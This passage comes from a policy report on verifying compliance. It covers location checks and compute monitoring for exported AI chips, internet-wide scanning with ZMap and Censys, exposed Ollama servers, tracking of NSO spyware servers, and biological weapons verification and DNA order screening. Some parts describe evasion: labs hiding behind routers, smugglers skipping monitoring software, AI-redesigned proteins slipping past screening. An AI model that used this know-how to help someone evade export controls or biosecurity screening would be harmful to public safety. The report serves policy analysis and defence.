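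However, Nvidia's own products support Foster's account. In his written statement to the Senate committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that Nvidia had developed and deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone. When Nvidia announced its monitoring software in December 2025, it described the software as optional for customers, and smugglers have no reason to install it. The technique therefore appears feasible on recent Nvidia chips whose owners cooperate, but it is much less certain that it would withstand years of attack by well-funded smugglers or work on every manufacturer's chips.

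The timeline is also disputed. Redesigning a chip typically takes two to three years, which would make a deadline of 180 days or even a year unrealistic. But a security specialist quoted by Transformer said that recent Nvidia processors already contain the key the method needs, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that a software update could take as little as six months. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of checks that the government could introduce in about a year.

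A system that works technically may still produce more warnings than officials can follow up. Suppose manufacturers have exported a million chips, and 1% fail to respond in a given month because of faults, power cuts or networks that their owners keep off the internet. Officials would then get 10,000 false alarms that month. They could cope by looking for clusters. A buyer with 5,000 chips should have about 50 unresponsive ones by chance, so a buyer whose chips all stopped responding at once would stand out. Feldgoise therefore describes location checks as a way to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. He thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter.

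Foreign buyers may worry that a chip that reports to American servers could also be controlled through them. In 2025, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors (hidden means of access) and no "kill switches" that could disable them remotely. Measuring a delay requires neither a back door nor a kill switch, and it doesn't expose the data on the chip or reveal the chip's exact position.

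CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, goes further and says that the act explicitly forbids back doors and kill switches. But the clause it quotes only forbids reading the act as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or a "geofencing mechanism" that limits where the chip will run, so a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily.

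Buyers might also distrust the chips whatever the law says. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such controls would preserve global trust in American technology, and Transformer notes that customers who object could turn to Huawei. In 2025 Huawei's chips were far behind American ones in quality and quantity, so few large buyers could have switched without losing computing power. Switching will become easier if Chinese chips catch up.

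Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which might serve an American company's local customers or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. Both would pass a location check. The article concludes that tracking is not feasible at scale. The example doesn't establish that, but it does expose a gap, because a Chinese company can rent chips abroad and train an AI system over the internet without moving any hardware. The defence bill would address this separately by requiring a licence for remote access to AI chips.

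### Checking what the chips compute

A limit on training needs information about use as well as location. Baker and colleagues split the problem in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the work an owner declares is what the owner says it is, and they have to make sure that no large amount of computing goes undeclared. The six layers proposed for this differ in what they would reveal:

| Layer | What it reveals | What it can leave secret | Readiness in 2025 |
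|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | which code, model and data the chip used | the contents of the model and data | some features common, but not secure enough for rival states |
| Taps on the network between chips | whether the traffic fits the declared work | the traffic itself, if a trusted device analyses it | needs further design, and new hardware in the strongest form |
| Power sensors and re-running of declared work | how hard the chips worked, and whether samples of the work can be reproduced | the model and data, if they stay in a secured cluster | unsolved technical problems |
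| Whistleblower programmes | violations known to the staff | anything outside a narrow list of violations | ready, with uncertain effect |
| Interviews with staff | contradictions between accounts | technical details that the questions avoid | ready, with uncertain effect |
| National intelligence | whatever agencies can collect, including on hidden sites | little on the target's side | already in use, but hard for others to check |

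When a chip is switched on, a function called secure boot lets it run only firmware with an approved signature. Confidential Computing keeps data encrypted while the chip works on it and can produce signed evidence of which program is running. During training, the chip could periodically log a short fingerprint of the model, which would change if the model changed but couldn't be used to reconstruct it. Inspectors could later compare the log with the owner's declaration.

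This layer could leave the smallest margin of error, but both sides have to trust the chip. If the United States and China signed an agreement, Chinese inspectors would have to believe that an American manufacturer had not built in a way to forge the logs, and American inspectors would have to believe the same about Huawei. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning finished chips and comparing their layout with the published design, but they list reliable ways to do this as an unsolved research problem.

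Network taps avoid some of this because engineers from both sides could design and examine them together. During training, the chips constantly exchange intermediate results. A device on the cables between them could record that traffic and check whether the declared work would produce it. Inspectors could fit some versions to existing chips, including chips that neither side trusts. The most secure versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Researchers have yet to work out how to prove from the traffic that a cluster did only what its owner declared.

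The third layer checks whether the chips did the work the developer declared. During training, a developer regularly saves the state of the model in files called checkpoints. An inspector can pick two neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the declared work from the earlier one on a separate cluster that both sides trust, and see whether the result matches the later one. If a developer has falsified 5% of the intervals between checkpoints and the inspector picks 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one false interval is about 95% (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

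Shorter intervals take less computing to check but more storage, so developers and inspectors would have to balance the two. If a run is divided into 1,000 intervals, checking 60 of them means repeating 6% of the run. For a run on 100,000 chips, that would occupy 6,000 chips for as long as the original run took. With 100,000 intervals, the same number of checks would occupy only 60 chips. But a checkpoint of a very large model can take up ten terabytes, and 100,000 of them would fill an exabyte (a million terabytes) of storage.

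Matching the results is also difficult. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and thousands of them working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so repeating the same computation can give slightly different results. Inspectors have to tolerate small differences or force the chips to work in a fixed order. They also need ways to recognise code and data designed to pass the test while serving another purpose.

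Re-running can confirm only the work that an owner declares. To look for undeclared work, inspectors would compare the declared total with the amount of computing the site's chips could have done in the same time.

Power meters help because busy chips draw more electricity than idle ones. They do not measure how efficiently the chips work, so inspectors would have to estimate what share of peak speed the chips achieve. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents that achieves 40% of its peak can perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If the inspectors' estimate is uncertain by 10%, they could overlook 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for 25 training runs of 10²⁵. At a site with 1,000 chips, they could overlook only 2.5 × 10²⁴. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty at large plutonium plants. This difficulty is one reason to combine the accounts with taps, whose errors have a different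 cause.

Sensors and taps also have to stay where the inspectors put them. Baker and colleagues do not count cameras as one of the six layers, but cameras and seals could reveal that somebody had opened a server, moved chips or disconnected a meter. A camera shows physical activity around the machines but not what program they are running. Cameras are an established technology, but the tamper-proof server enclosures that the third layer also needs still need design work.

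The three layers that depend on people need far less engineering. A government could open a reporting channel or start interviewing staff while engineers were still working on taps and sensors. But a state may punish people who report violations, and better lie detection would also help any government that wanted to interrogate its critics. Intelligence agencies often cannot show their evidence to anyone else. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve the use of any monitoring tool that could also shut chips down.

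They expect that states could eventually build six layers that each provide meaningful evidence, but that violators could get round the technical layers until research has progressed substantially. In 2025, many of the devices did not exist or had not faced a serious attempt to defeat them. The location tests published in 2026 did not measure whether inspectors could detect a hidden training run. Tee and Happel's fingerprints could help to identify the chips in a cluster, and CSET's simulations compared the cost of finding diverted chips.

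### Chips made without these features

New rules apply most easily to new chips. The H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, was its first AI chip with Confidential Computing, so earlier models cannot produce the same signed evidence about their work. Even an H100 needs suitable software before it can respond to a location check, and somebody who bought one from a smuggler is unlikely to install it. The Chip Security Act's requirement would apply when chips are exported or transferred, so it would do little about those already in China.

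Older chips will make up a shrinking share of the world's computing capacity. If the total doubles every year, the chips in use today will account for an eighth of it after three years. But their absolute capacity will remain large. If 5% of the 450,000 chips in the smuggling estimate fail every year, about 350,000 would still be working after five years. If each is as fast as an H100, an owner who gathered 100,000 of them and ran them at 40% of their peak speed could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about five months. Gathering that many would be difficult because they belong to many owners, but fewer chips would be enough to exceed a lower limit on training runs.

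Replacing such chips is possible but expensive. A million new chips at roughly $30,000 each would cost $30 billion, though faster models could do the same work in smaller numbers. Inspectors could instead leave the old chips in use, record their serial numbers, place them in declared buildings and attach taps and power sensors from outside. Baker and colleagues therefore consider these layers of monitoring the best way to adapt existing hardware.

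Both solutions work only if the chips' owner comes forward. Chips that nobody can trace to an owner will not respond to a server, and inspectors cannot attach a sensor to a machine they have not found. To find those chips, inspectors would still depend on sales records, satellite images and informants.

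## Scanning the internet

A chip can report its location only if its owner installs suitable software, but most ordinary internet servers can be detected without it because they reply to anyone who contacts them. An *internet-wide scan* sends a probe to every public address in IPv4, the older internet address system, and records which ones answer.

An address is a number that the network uses to deliver data to the right place. The older address system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, of which about 3.7 billion are available for public use. Each address has 65,536 ports, which are numbered channels that keep the traffic of different programs apart. Web servers, for example, traditionally use port 80 for unencrypted connections and port 443 for encrypted ones. A probe is a short message to one port at one address, usually the opening message of a normal connection. If a program accepts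 connections on that port, the machine sends a positive reply. If the machine is on but no program uses the port, it normally sends a refusal. Most addresses send nothing back. After a positive reply, the scanner can complete the connection and collect details such as the name and version of the software.

### How ZMap scans

Until 2013, scanning the whole internet with standard tools took weeks or required many machines. *ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) presented a free program of the same name that scanned one port on every public address in about 44 minutes, from a single entry-level server at the University of Michigan. The standard tool, Nmap, kept track of every probe and resent those that got no answer. ZMap does neither, which is largely why it was about 1,300 times faster.

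A scanner that worked through the addresses in numerical order would flood one network after another with probes. ZMap visits them in an order that looks random, but it doesn't need to store a shuffled list of four billion addresses. It calculates each address from the one before:

next address = (current address × g) mod p

Here p is 4,294,967,311, the smallest prime number above 2³², and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. ZMap picks the multiplier g so that the sequence passes through every number from 1 to p − 1 before it returns to its starting point. For example, with p = 7 and g = 3, a sequence starting from 1 continues 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then returns to 1. The program has to store only the multiplier, the first address and the current address. It skips reserved addresses and those whose owners have asked not to be scanned.

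ZMap also does not need a list of the probes it has sent. It combines each target's address with a secret number to produce a short code, and puts this code in parts of the probe that affect the reply. When a reply arrives, ZMap recalculates the code from the sender's address and discards the reply if the codes do not match. Because it does not detect lost probes, it misses some machines. Its creators estimated that one probe per address found 98% of the machines accepting connections. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) describes later research which found that a single probe missed about 2.7% of web servers.

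A standard one-gigabit connection can carry about 1.49 million of these probes a second. A full scan of one port therefore takes

3.7 billion addresses ÷ 1.49 million probes a second ≈ 2,480 seconds, or about 41 minutes

A 2014 version of ZMap, using a connection ten times as fast, could scan one port across the internet in 4.5 minutes, according to the ZMap Project's *About the Project*. No satellite company can photograph the whole Earth that often. But scanning all 65,536 ports on the slower connection would take more than five years, and many programs use unexpected ports. Only about 3% of web services are on port 80, the standard port for unencrypted web traffic.

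### From single scans to a continuous map

Scanning has since become routine. In *Have you SYN me?*, Griffioen, Koursiounis and colleagues (2024) recorded the messages that reached roughly 71,500 unused addresses, where nobody has an ordinary reason to send anything. They counted 11 million scanning packets a day in 2015 and 345 million in 2024. At the 2024 rate, each address received one every 18 seconds on average. Most of the growth came before 2020.

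Durumeric and colleagues attributed 35% of this kind of scanning traffic worldwide in the first three months of 2024 to ZMap. The true share may be higher, because they identified ZMap by a number it writes into each probe, and some modified copies leave that number out. Security companies now send most ZMap traffic. Criminals use it too, and have built it into the malware behind at least two networks of hijacked devices.

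The company Censys, which grew out of the same research group, keeps a continuously updated map of the internet. It scans from Chicago, Frankfurt and Hong Kong because some networks are temporarily unreachable from one place or block visitors from certain countries. It probes the most common ports every day and all 65,536 ports about every nine months. Between these full scans, it uses statistical models to predict where else a service is likely to be. Censys checks each known service at least daily and removes it from the map after three days without a response.

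Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Censys*, tested this map against a separate scan of a random 0.1% of all combinations of address and port. They estimate that Censys lists 98% of the services on the ten most popular ports and 97% on the top hundred, but only 62% across all ports. They also looked up random addresses in five search engines of this kind and checked whether the listed services still existed:

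| Search engine | Services listed | Estimated share accurate | Estimated accurate services, without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 794 million | 92% | 730 million |
| Shodan | 810 million | 68% | 550 million |
| Fofa | 3.1 billion | 20% | 403 million |
| ZoomEye | 3.5 billion | 10% | 346 million |
| Netlas | 877 million | 49% | 270 million |

The company's own staff ran this comparison, so they had an interest in the result. But their explanation is easy to check. Some of ZoomEye's entries were more than three years old. A regulator who relied on the longest list would send inspectors mostly to machines that had moved or shut down.

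New machines also appear on the map quickly. The researchers put 100 decoy servers online and found that Censys took 12 hours on average to reach a service on them, while Shodan took about 77 hours. Within a week, Censys had found every type of service on the decoys.

### Industrial equipment

Industrial control systems run pumps, valves and ventilation. Many are at unstaffed sites, so operators connect them to the internet to adjust them remotely. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) puts the number exposed to the public internet at about 134,000 in early 2026, up from 129,000 in 2024. Censys corrected its figures in August after a closer look suggested that some of the machines were probably not control systems.

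Bad labels can produce much bigger errors. In 2024 Shodan listed 216,000 machines running CODESYS, a common industrial program, but Durumeric and colleagues could confirm only about 2,600. Shodan had searched one port for replies containing the words "operating" and "system", which hundreds of thousands of ordinary web servers also send, so nearly 99% of its listings were wrong. Censys applies the label only if a machine completes an exchange in the program's own protocol, and about 2,500 of its 2,700 listings proved correct.

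A scan by Censys led directly to a response in October 2024. It found that 268 American towns and cities had water-system control screens that anyone could operate without a password. The US Environmental Protection Agency worked with the utilities to take more than 97% of the screens offline. Enforcement was easy because the owners had exposed the screens by mistake and wanted to fix the problem.

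Often nobody can tell who owns an exposed control system, because about 70% of them use consumer or mobile networks, where public records name the telephone company instead of the business that runs the equipment. Anyone trying to warn the owner needs to know who it is, but attackers can break in without knowing. In July 2026 American agencies warned that attackers were changing the passwords on exposed controllers to lock out their operators, and reported incidents in at least seven states. Some towns had to tell residents to boil their water.

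### Secret spyware servers

Keeping an address unlisted gives little protection from a full scan. In 2013, the creators of ZMap, an internet scanning tool, used it to find 86% of the hidden entry points, or "bridges", of the anonymity network Tor. Tor keeps bridges off its public list so that governments cannot easily block them.

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, used scans against a more determined opponent, the Israeli company NSO Group. NSO sells governments Pegasus, a program that turns a phone into a spying device. In August 2016 somebody sent a Pegasus link to Ahmed Mansoor, an activist in the United Arab Emirates. Citizen Lab's *HIDE AND SEEK* (2018) explains how the researchers opened the link and studied the server behind it. The server showed unexpected visitors a harmless-looking decoy page, but the code for that page was probably unique to the spyware.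 A scan for servers that behaved the same way found 237.

All the servers the researchers had detected, except those used against Mansoor, went offline at least two days before publication. NSO then removed the decoy pages, and its new servers closed the connection without sending anything unless a visitor used a valid link. The researchers found a new way to recognise these servers, based partly on how they set up encrypted connections. By August 2018 they had found 1,091 addresses and sorted most of them into 36 groups, each probably run by a different customer. They did not publish the exact characteristics they had searched for, because others could have used them to list NSO's servers.

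The researchers looked for the victims' countries by asking tens of thousands of internet providers' servers for the addresses of Pegasus servers. When an infected phone contacts a Pegasus server by name, its provider looks up the address and stores it for a short time, often a few minutes. If a provider's server had already stored the address for part of that time, one of the provider's customers had probably looked up the name recently. The method linked 33 of the 36 groups to suspected infections in 45 countries. Some countries may be wrong, because a phone can route its traffic through another country.

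Citizen Lab succeeded because Pegasus servers had to accept connections from phones all over the world. It also had a sample to start from, which came from a target who suspected something, not from a scan.

### AI models on open servers

Many people run AI models on their own computers with a free program called Ollama. It normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, and it doesn't require a password. Researchers' counts of these open servers vary widely.

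*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) used data from Fofa to identify 320,102 public services related to AI language models in April 2025, including 155,423 Ollama servers. If Fofa's general accuracy of 20% applied here, the true number of Ollama servers would be about 31,000, but the researchers refined their searches and checked some results by hand. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and Censys, counted 175,108 Ollama servers over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared in the scans only once, and a core of 23,000 accounted for most of the activity.

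Two counts from Shodan differ even more. Security researchers at Cisco found 1,139 open Ollama servers in September 2025. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026), from the newsletter insecurestack, reports more than 25,000 from the same search in April 2026, partly because Shodan had become better at recognising the program. Two other scans in 2026 found fewer than that. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 in February, and the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 on 10 November. According to KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026), 4,209 of the servers in Rapid7's scan showed signs that strangers had used them, such as models loaded from unfamiliar addresses.

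These figures cannot show whether the number is rising or falling, because each group counted differently. Repeated counts by one company are a better guide. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys found AI-related software on 164,088 addresses in October 2025 and on 267,915 in July 2026, an increase of 63%. The most common program was n8n, which automates office tasks, so most of these machines may not run a model themselves. Scans can also track the spread of a new program almost from its release. The first version of the AI agent OpenClaw with a control panel came out in January 2026. Censys found two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by 7 April.

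None of this reveals much about AI training. Ollama runs finished models, and the most common size on the servers in SentinelLABS's scans, 8 to 14 billion parameters, can run on a single good graphics card. The counts are more relevant to a rule against using or distributing a particular model, because they suggest that a government would struggle to recall a model once developers release it for download. SentinelLABS found the servers in 130 countries and could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of them, depending on the method.

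### Machines that scans miss

The newer address system, IPv6, is too large to scan address by address. One standard block, which a provider might assign to a single household, holds 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) addresses. At 1.49 million probes a second, scanning it would take about 390,000 years. Scanners therefore probe only the IPv6 addresses they can find in other ways, such as by looking up known website names. Most services on IPv6 also have an address in the older system, where a scan can find them, but owners don't have to provide one.

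Homes and offices usually connect many machines through a single public address. The router tracks the connections those machines open and passes the replies back to them. A probe from outside isn't part of any of these connections, so the router normally discards it. A scan of a university may therefore find a few public servers but none of the thousands of computers behind the router.

Cloud companies can similarly host thousands of websites at one address, where the server delivers a site only to a visitor who asks for it by name. Durumeric and colleagues say that most web services can be reached only by name. A scanner that knows the address but not the name gets an error or a general page.

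Owners can also refuse to be scanned. By 2025, Censys had excluded 39 organisations at their request, whose addresses made up 0.03% of the address space. Other networks block its probes without requesting exclusion. Scans also cannot reach machines that are not connected to the internet.

### Reading what organisations publish

Certificate logs help scanners find sites that they can reach only by name. A certificate is a file that proves to a browser that it has reached the genuine website. After issuers gave certificates to impostors in several cases, the major browsers began to require issuers to record each new certificate in a public log. The logs were meant to expose fraud, but they also provide a running list of website names. Censys reads the logs continuously and visits the sites they list. A name can reveal a project or a supplier before the site has any visitors. However, certificates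 that an organisation issues for its own internal machines don't normally appear in the logs.

Other public documents describe the work itself. Scientific papers name the authors, their institution and often the equipment they used. Procurement notices list what a public body wants to buy, and job advertisements describe the skills it lacks. Epoch AI uses permits for data centres to estimate their power. Software can collect these texts, pick out names and technical terms, and connect a purchase in one document with a researcher in another.

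To test how much procurement notices reveal about military technology, CSET researchers Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy searched more than 66,000 purchasing records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), they reported finding 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, about 0.5% of the total. Only about 8% of the 273 suppliers they identified appeared on American export control or sanctions lists. But the sample contained only what the buyers chose to publish. Without knowing how many contracts stayed secret, nobody can calculate the chance that this method would detect a given project.

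People sometimes publish secrets without meaning to. In 2021 Bellingcat searched websites where students share flashcards and found that American soldiers had used flashcards to memorise security details of nuclear weapons sites in Europe. Some cards identified which shelters at a Dutch air base held the weapons.

A sudden lack of publications can also be a sign of secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for reactions to his work on nuclear fission and found that American and British scientists had almost stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. By then, Soviet spies had already reported on the British programme. Flyorov could notice the drop in publications because the missing authors were famous and had been publishing often.

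Published texts also lag behind the research they describe. The American patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, and the government can order it kept secret for longer. More than 5,000 such orders are in force. A scientific paper may appear a year or more after the experiment, which would be too late to prevent an accident with a pathogen.

Screening papers by machine also produces many false alarms. Suppose a program reads three million papers a year, roughly the world's output in science and engineering, and 300 of them describe restricted work. If it flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest, it will produce 270 correct warnings and about 30,000 false ones. Specialists would have to read more than a hundred flagged papers for each real case, and many of those cases would be legal where the work was done.

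### A laboratory that does not want to be found

A laboratory's router discards messages that nobody inside has requested, so the laboratory can use the internet while its address looks unused to a scanner. Most addresses send no reply, so the lack of a reply is very little evidence that a building is empty or that its owner is obeying a rule. An AI training cluster is no easier to find by scanning, because its chips exchange their results over cables inside the building.

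Scans can still find a secret laboratory if its staff make a mistake, such as connecting a control panel to the wrong network. If the chance of such a mistake were 2% each month, the chance of at least one over three years would be about 52% (1 − 0.98³⁶). Whoever found the panel would then have to recognise what it belonged to. In 2024 Censys confirmed about 13,000 exposed systems using BACnet, a common standard for controlling heating and ventilation. High-security biology laboratories need carefully controlled ventilation, but so do hospitals, and offices use the same equipment.

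Internet scans and public texts are more useful for investigating a suspect than for finding one. An inspector who already has a company's name can look up its past addresses, certificates and purchases, along with its staff's past publications, and compare them with what the company says. This works best on large projects, which have to recruit many specialists, some of whom will have published before. A few biologists who have never published might leave no trace in either source.

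## Monitoring biological research

A small group of biologists who never publish leaves little trace online, and most other kinds of monitoring would not detect them either. Their laboratory may use no more electricity than a small clinic. A vaccine maker uses the same kinds of fermenters, freezers and safety cabinets as a weapons programme would, so even a visitor might not be able to tell what the laboratory was for.

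Organisms also multiply, so inspectors cannot rely on tracking quantities, as they do with nuclear material. If someone removes a kilogram of plutonium, the stock remains a kilogram short, but a bacterium that divides every half-hour can have a billion descendants in 15 hours. Someone can take an invisible trace from a tube and leave the stock looking untouched, and a state that destroys tonnes of an agent can start again from one vial.

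### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union built the largest known biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. About a year after signing, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made drugs and vaccines and secretly developed weapons. By the late 1980s Biopreparat employed roughly 30,000 people at about 40 sites. Former officials have estimated that the whole programme, including its military and agricultural branches, employed about 60,000 people.

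Western intelligence agencies suspected parts of the Soviet biological weapons program. Satellites had photographed a test site on an island in the Aral Sea, and in April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some prominent American scientists found this plausible. The dispute lasted until 1992, when President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Researchers then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

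But the agencies had not understood what Biopreparat was. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a programme far larger than Western analysts had imagined. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and added much more. Biopreparat had existed for about 15 years before Pasechnik spoke. If he was the only one of its 30,000 employees to come forward in that time, the rate was about thirty times lower than the one in a thousand used in the earlier example of a secret data centre. Many employees did not know the real purpose of their work, and few could leave the country.

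On-site visits did not settle the matter quickly either. American and British specialists visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work, but their hosts denied any weapons purpose. A 1992 agreement with Russia on further visits broke down within a few years, and Western inspectors never entered Russia's military biological laboratories.

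Purchase records worked better in Iraq, where the 1991 ceasefire gave United Nations inspectors unusual powers. They learned that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow microbes, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but it did not admit putting them into weapons until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the following month. The inspectors could follow the purchases because the programme was large and they had the power to demand explanations. They would be unlikely to have these advantages with a small laboratory in a country that had not been defeated in war.

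### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. The same organism may therefore be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another. The treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. In 1986, members promised to exchange information every year about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks. In recent years only a little over half have done so, and no international body checks the reports.

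When diplomats wrote the treaty, the Soviet Union opposed inspections and many Western officials thought biological weapons had little military value. Attitudes changed after the Soviet and Iraqi programmes came to light. From 1995 to 2001 members negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare their defence programmes and certain laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have visited some randomly selected sites among these and investigated suspected violations.

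The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, arguing that it would expose defensive research and company secrets without catching cheats. Supporters accepted that visits could not prove compliance but expected them to make a cover story harder to maintain. The Soviet case gives this view some support, since the 1991 visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived. The protocol would probably have made another program like Biopreparat riskier to run but done little about undeclared laboratories.

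In 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, which put verification back on the agenda. Progress has been slow. The group's December 2025 session ended without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), one of a series by the observer Richard Guthrie. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) describes only modest progress in February. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed on the vast majority of the draft text by the end of August. The group's mandate allowed for one more session, which the United Nations' *Session Program* lists for 7 to 11 December 2026.

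Even a complete agreement would not create inspections. The draft would set up one body for scientific advice and another for cooperation and assistance, but on verification it mainly lists what members would discuss next. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to wonder about using the Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead. That treaty bans the use of biological weapons, so it would help investigate attacks rather than research.

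President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. American officials held an event on the idea in Geneva that December, but CBW Events noted that many aspects remained unresolved. Guthrie's account of the August session does not mention the proposal. AI could compare shipping records, scientific papers and satellite images far faster than people can, and might pick out purchases like Iraq's. It could not supply records that a government keeps secret, or determine from a list of equipment whether the owner was working on a vaccine or a weapon.

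Guthrie also points out that biological weapons spread less widely during the treaty's first half-century than many commentators had feared. The ban and the weapons' unreliability may both have contributed. The limited spread is weak evidence of compliance, because until 1989 most people would have counted the Soviet Union among the treaty's successes.

### Samples and laboratories

Since nobody can inspect every laboratory, governments try to control the materials and equipment laboratories need. About 40 governments coordinate their export controls on dangerous pathogens and specialised equipment through the Australia Group, an informal body. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) describes export controls and DNA screening as the main safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch, but argues that governments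 lack the awareness and enforcement capacity to keep up as the work becomes technically easier.

The United States also controls existing samples. Any American laboratory that wants to hold a pathogen on a government list has to register with the Federal Select Agent Program, whether or not it receives public money. The laboratory's staff undergo background checks, and federal inspectors visit. A little over 200 institutions are registered. The program is the closest thing in biology to nuclear safeguards, but inspectors cannot reliably tell from the amount in a freezer whether somebody has removed a sample. Registration also does not stop a trusted insider from misusing a pathogen. It took the FBI about seven years to conclude that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army laboratory, and some experts still dispute that conclusion.

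A 2023 survey by King's College London and George Mason University found only 51 laboratories of the highest safety level in operation. They are expensive buildings with elaborate ventilation, and most of their owners announce them. But much work on dangerous pathogens takes place one safety level lower, where there are thousands of laboratories, and someone willing to accept the danger could ignore the safety rules altogether.

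### Screening orders for DNA

Synthetic DNA is a more promising chokepoint because most laboratories buy it from specialised companies. A customer sends the sequence as text, and the company assembles the molecule. If the company screens its orders, it first uses software to compare the text with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so a specialist has to review the matches. The company also checks who the customer is and whether the order fits the customer's work. It can then fill the order, ask for an explanation, or refuse and tell the authorities.

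Gene synthesis companies began screening orders before any government required it. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes how leading companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and adopted a common procedure for checking sequences and customers. The consortium has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity for making genes. This figure measures capacity, not the share of companies that screen. That share is important because many small companies outside the consortium could matter more to a malicious buyer than one large member.

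Tests of screening have had mixed results. In an FBI-approved exercise, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed orders that suppliers ought to have questioned, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that some screening programs no longer recognised them. The developers then updated the programs, which flagged on average about 97% of the redesigns most likely to work. The Microsoft study was entirely computational, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would have been harmful.

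*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and each of those caught 90% of dangerous orders, screening would stop 72% of the dangerous orders sent to suppliers at random (0.8 × 0.9). A buyer who knew which suppliers were careless would get past screening far more often. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies to leave outsiders unsure which suppliers those are, a goal that is hard to reconcile with public lists of approved companies.

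American policy on DNA screening has changed direction several times. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how voluntary guidance in 2010 became a condition of federal funding under President Biden, and how an order by President Trump put that condition in doubt in 2025. The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026. It will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit organisation. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

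Suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids will have to verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They will also have to send orders to a screening service that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. NIST will also place test orders. Until now the government has mostly taken suppliers' word that they screened orders, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and for up to five years.

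Companies and individuals without federal funding are exempt, as are suppliers that sell only to them. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of reporting by *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy. He calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to do all this work in time.

Two bills in Congress could close the gap. The Senate version, from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require every company that supplies American customers to screen orders, and would subject suppliers to audits and test orders, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers called for such a law (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*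 (2026)). Manufacturers that already screen have a commercial reason to support it, because they compete with companies that save the expense.

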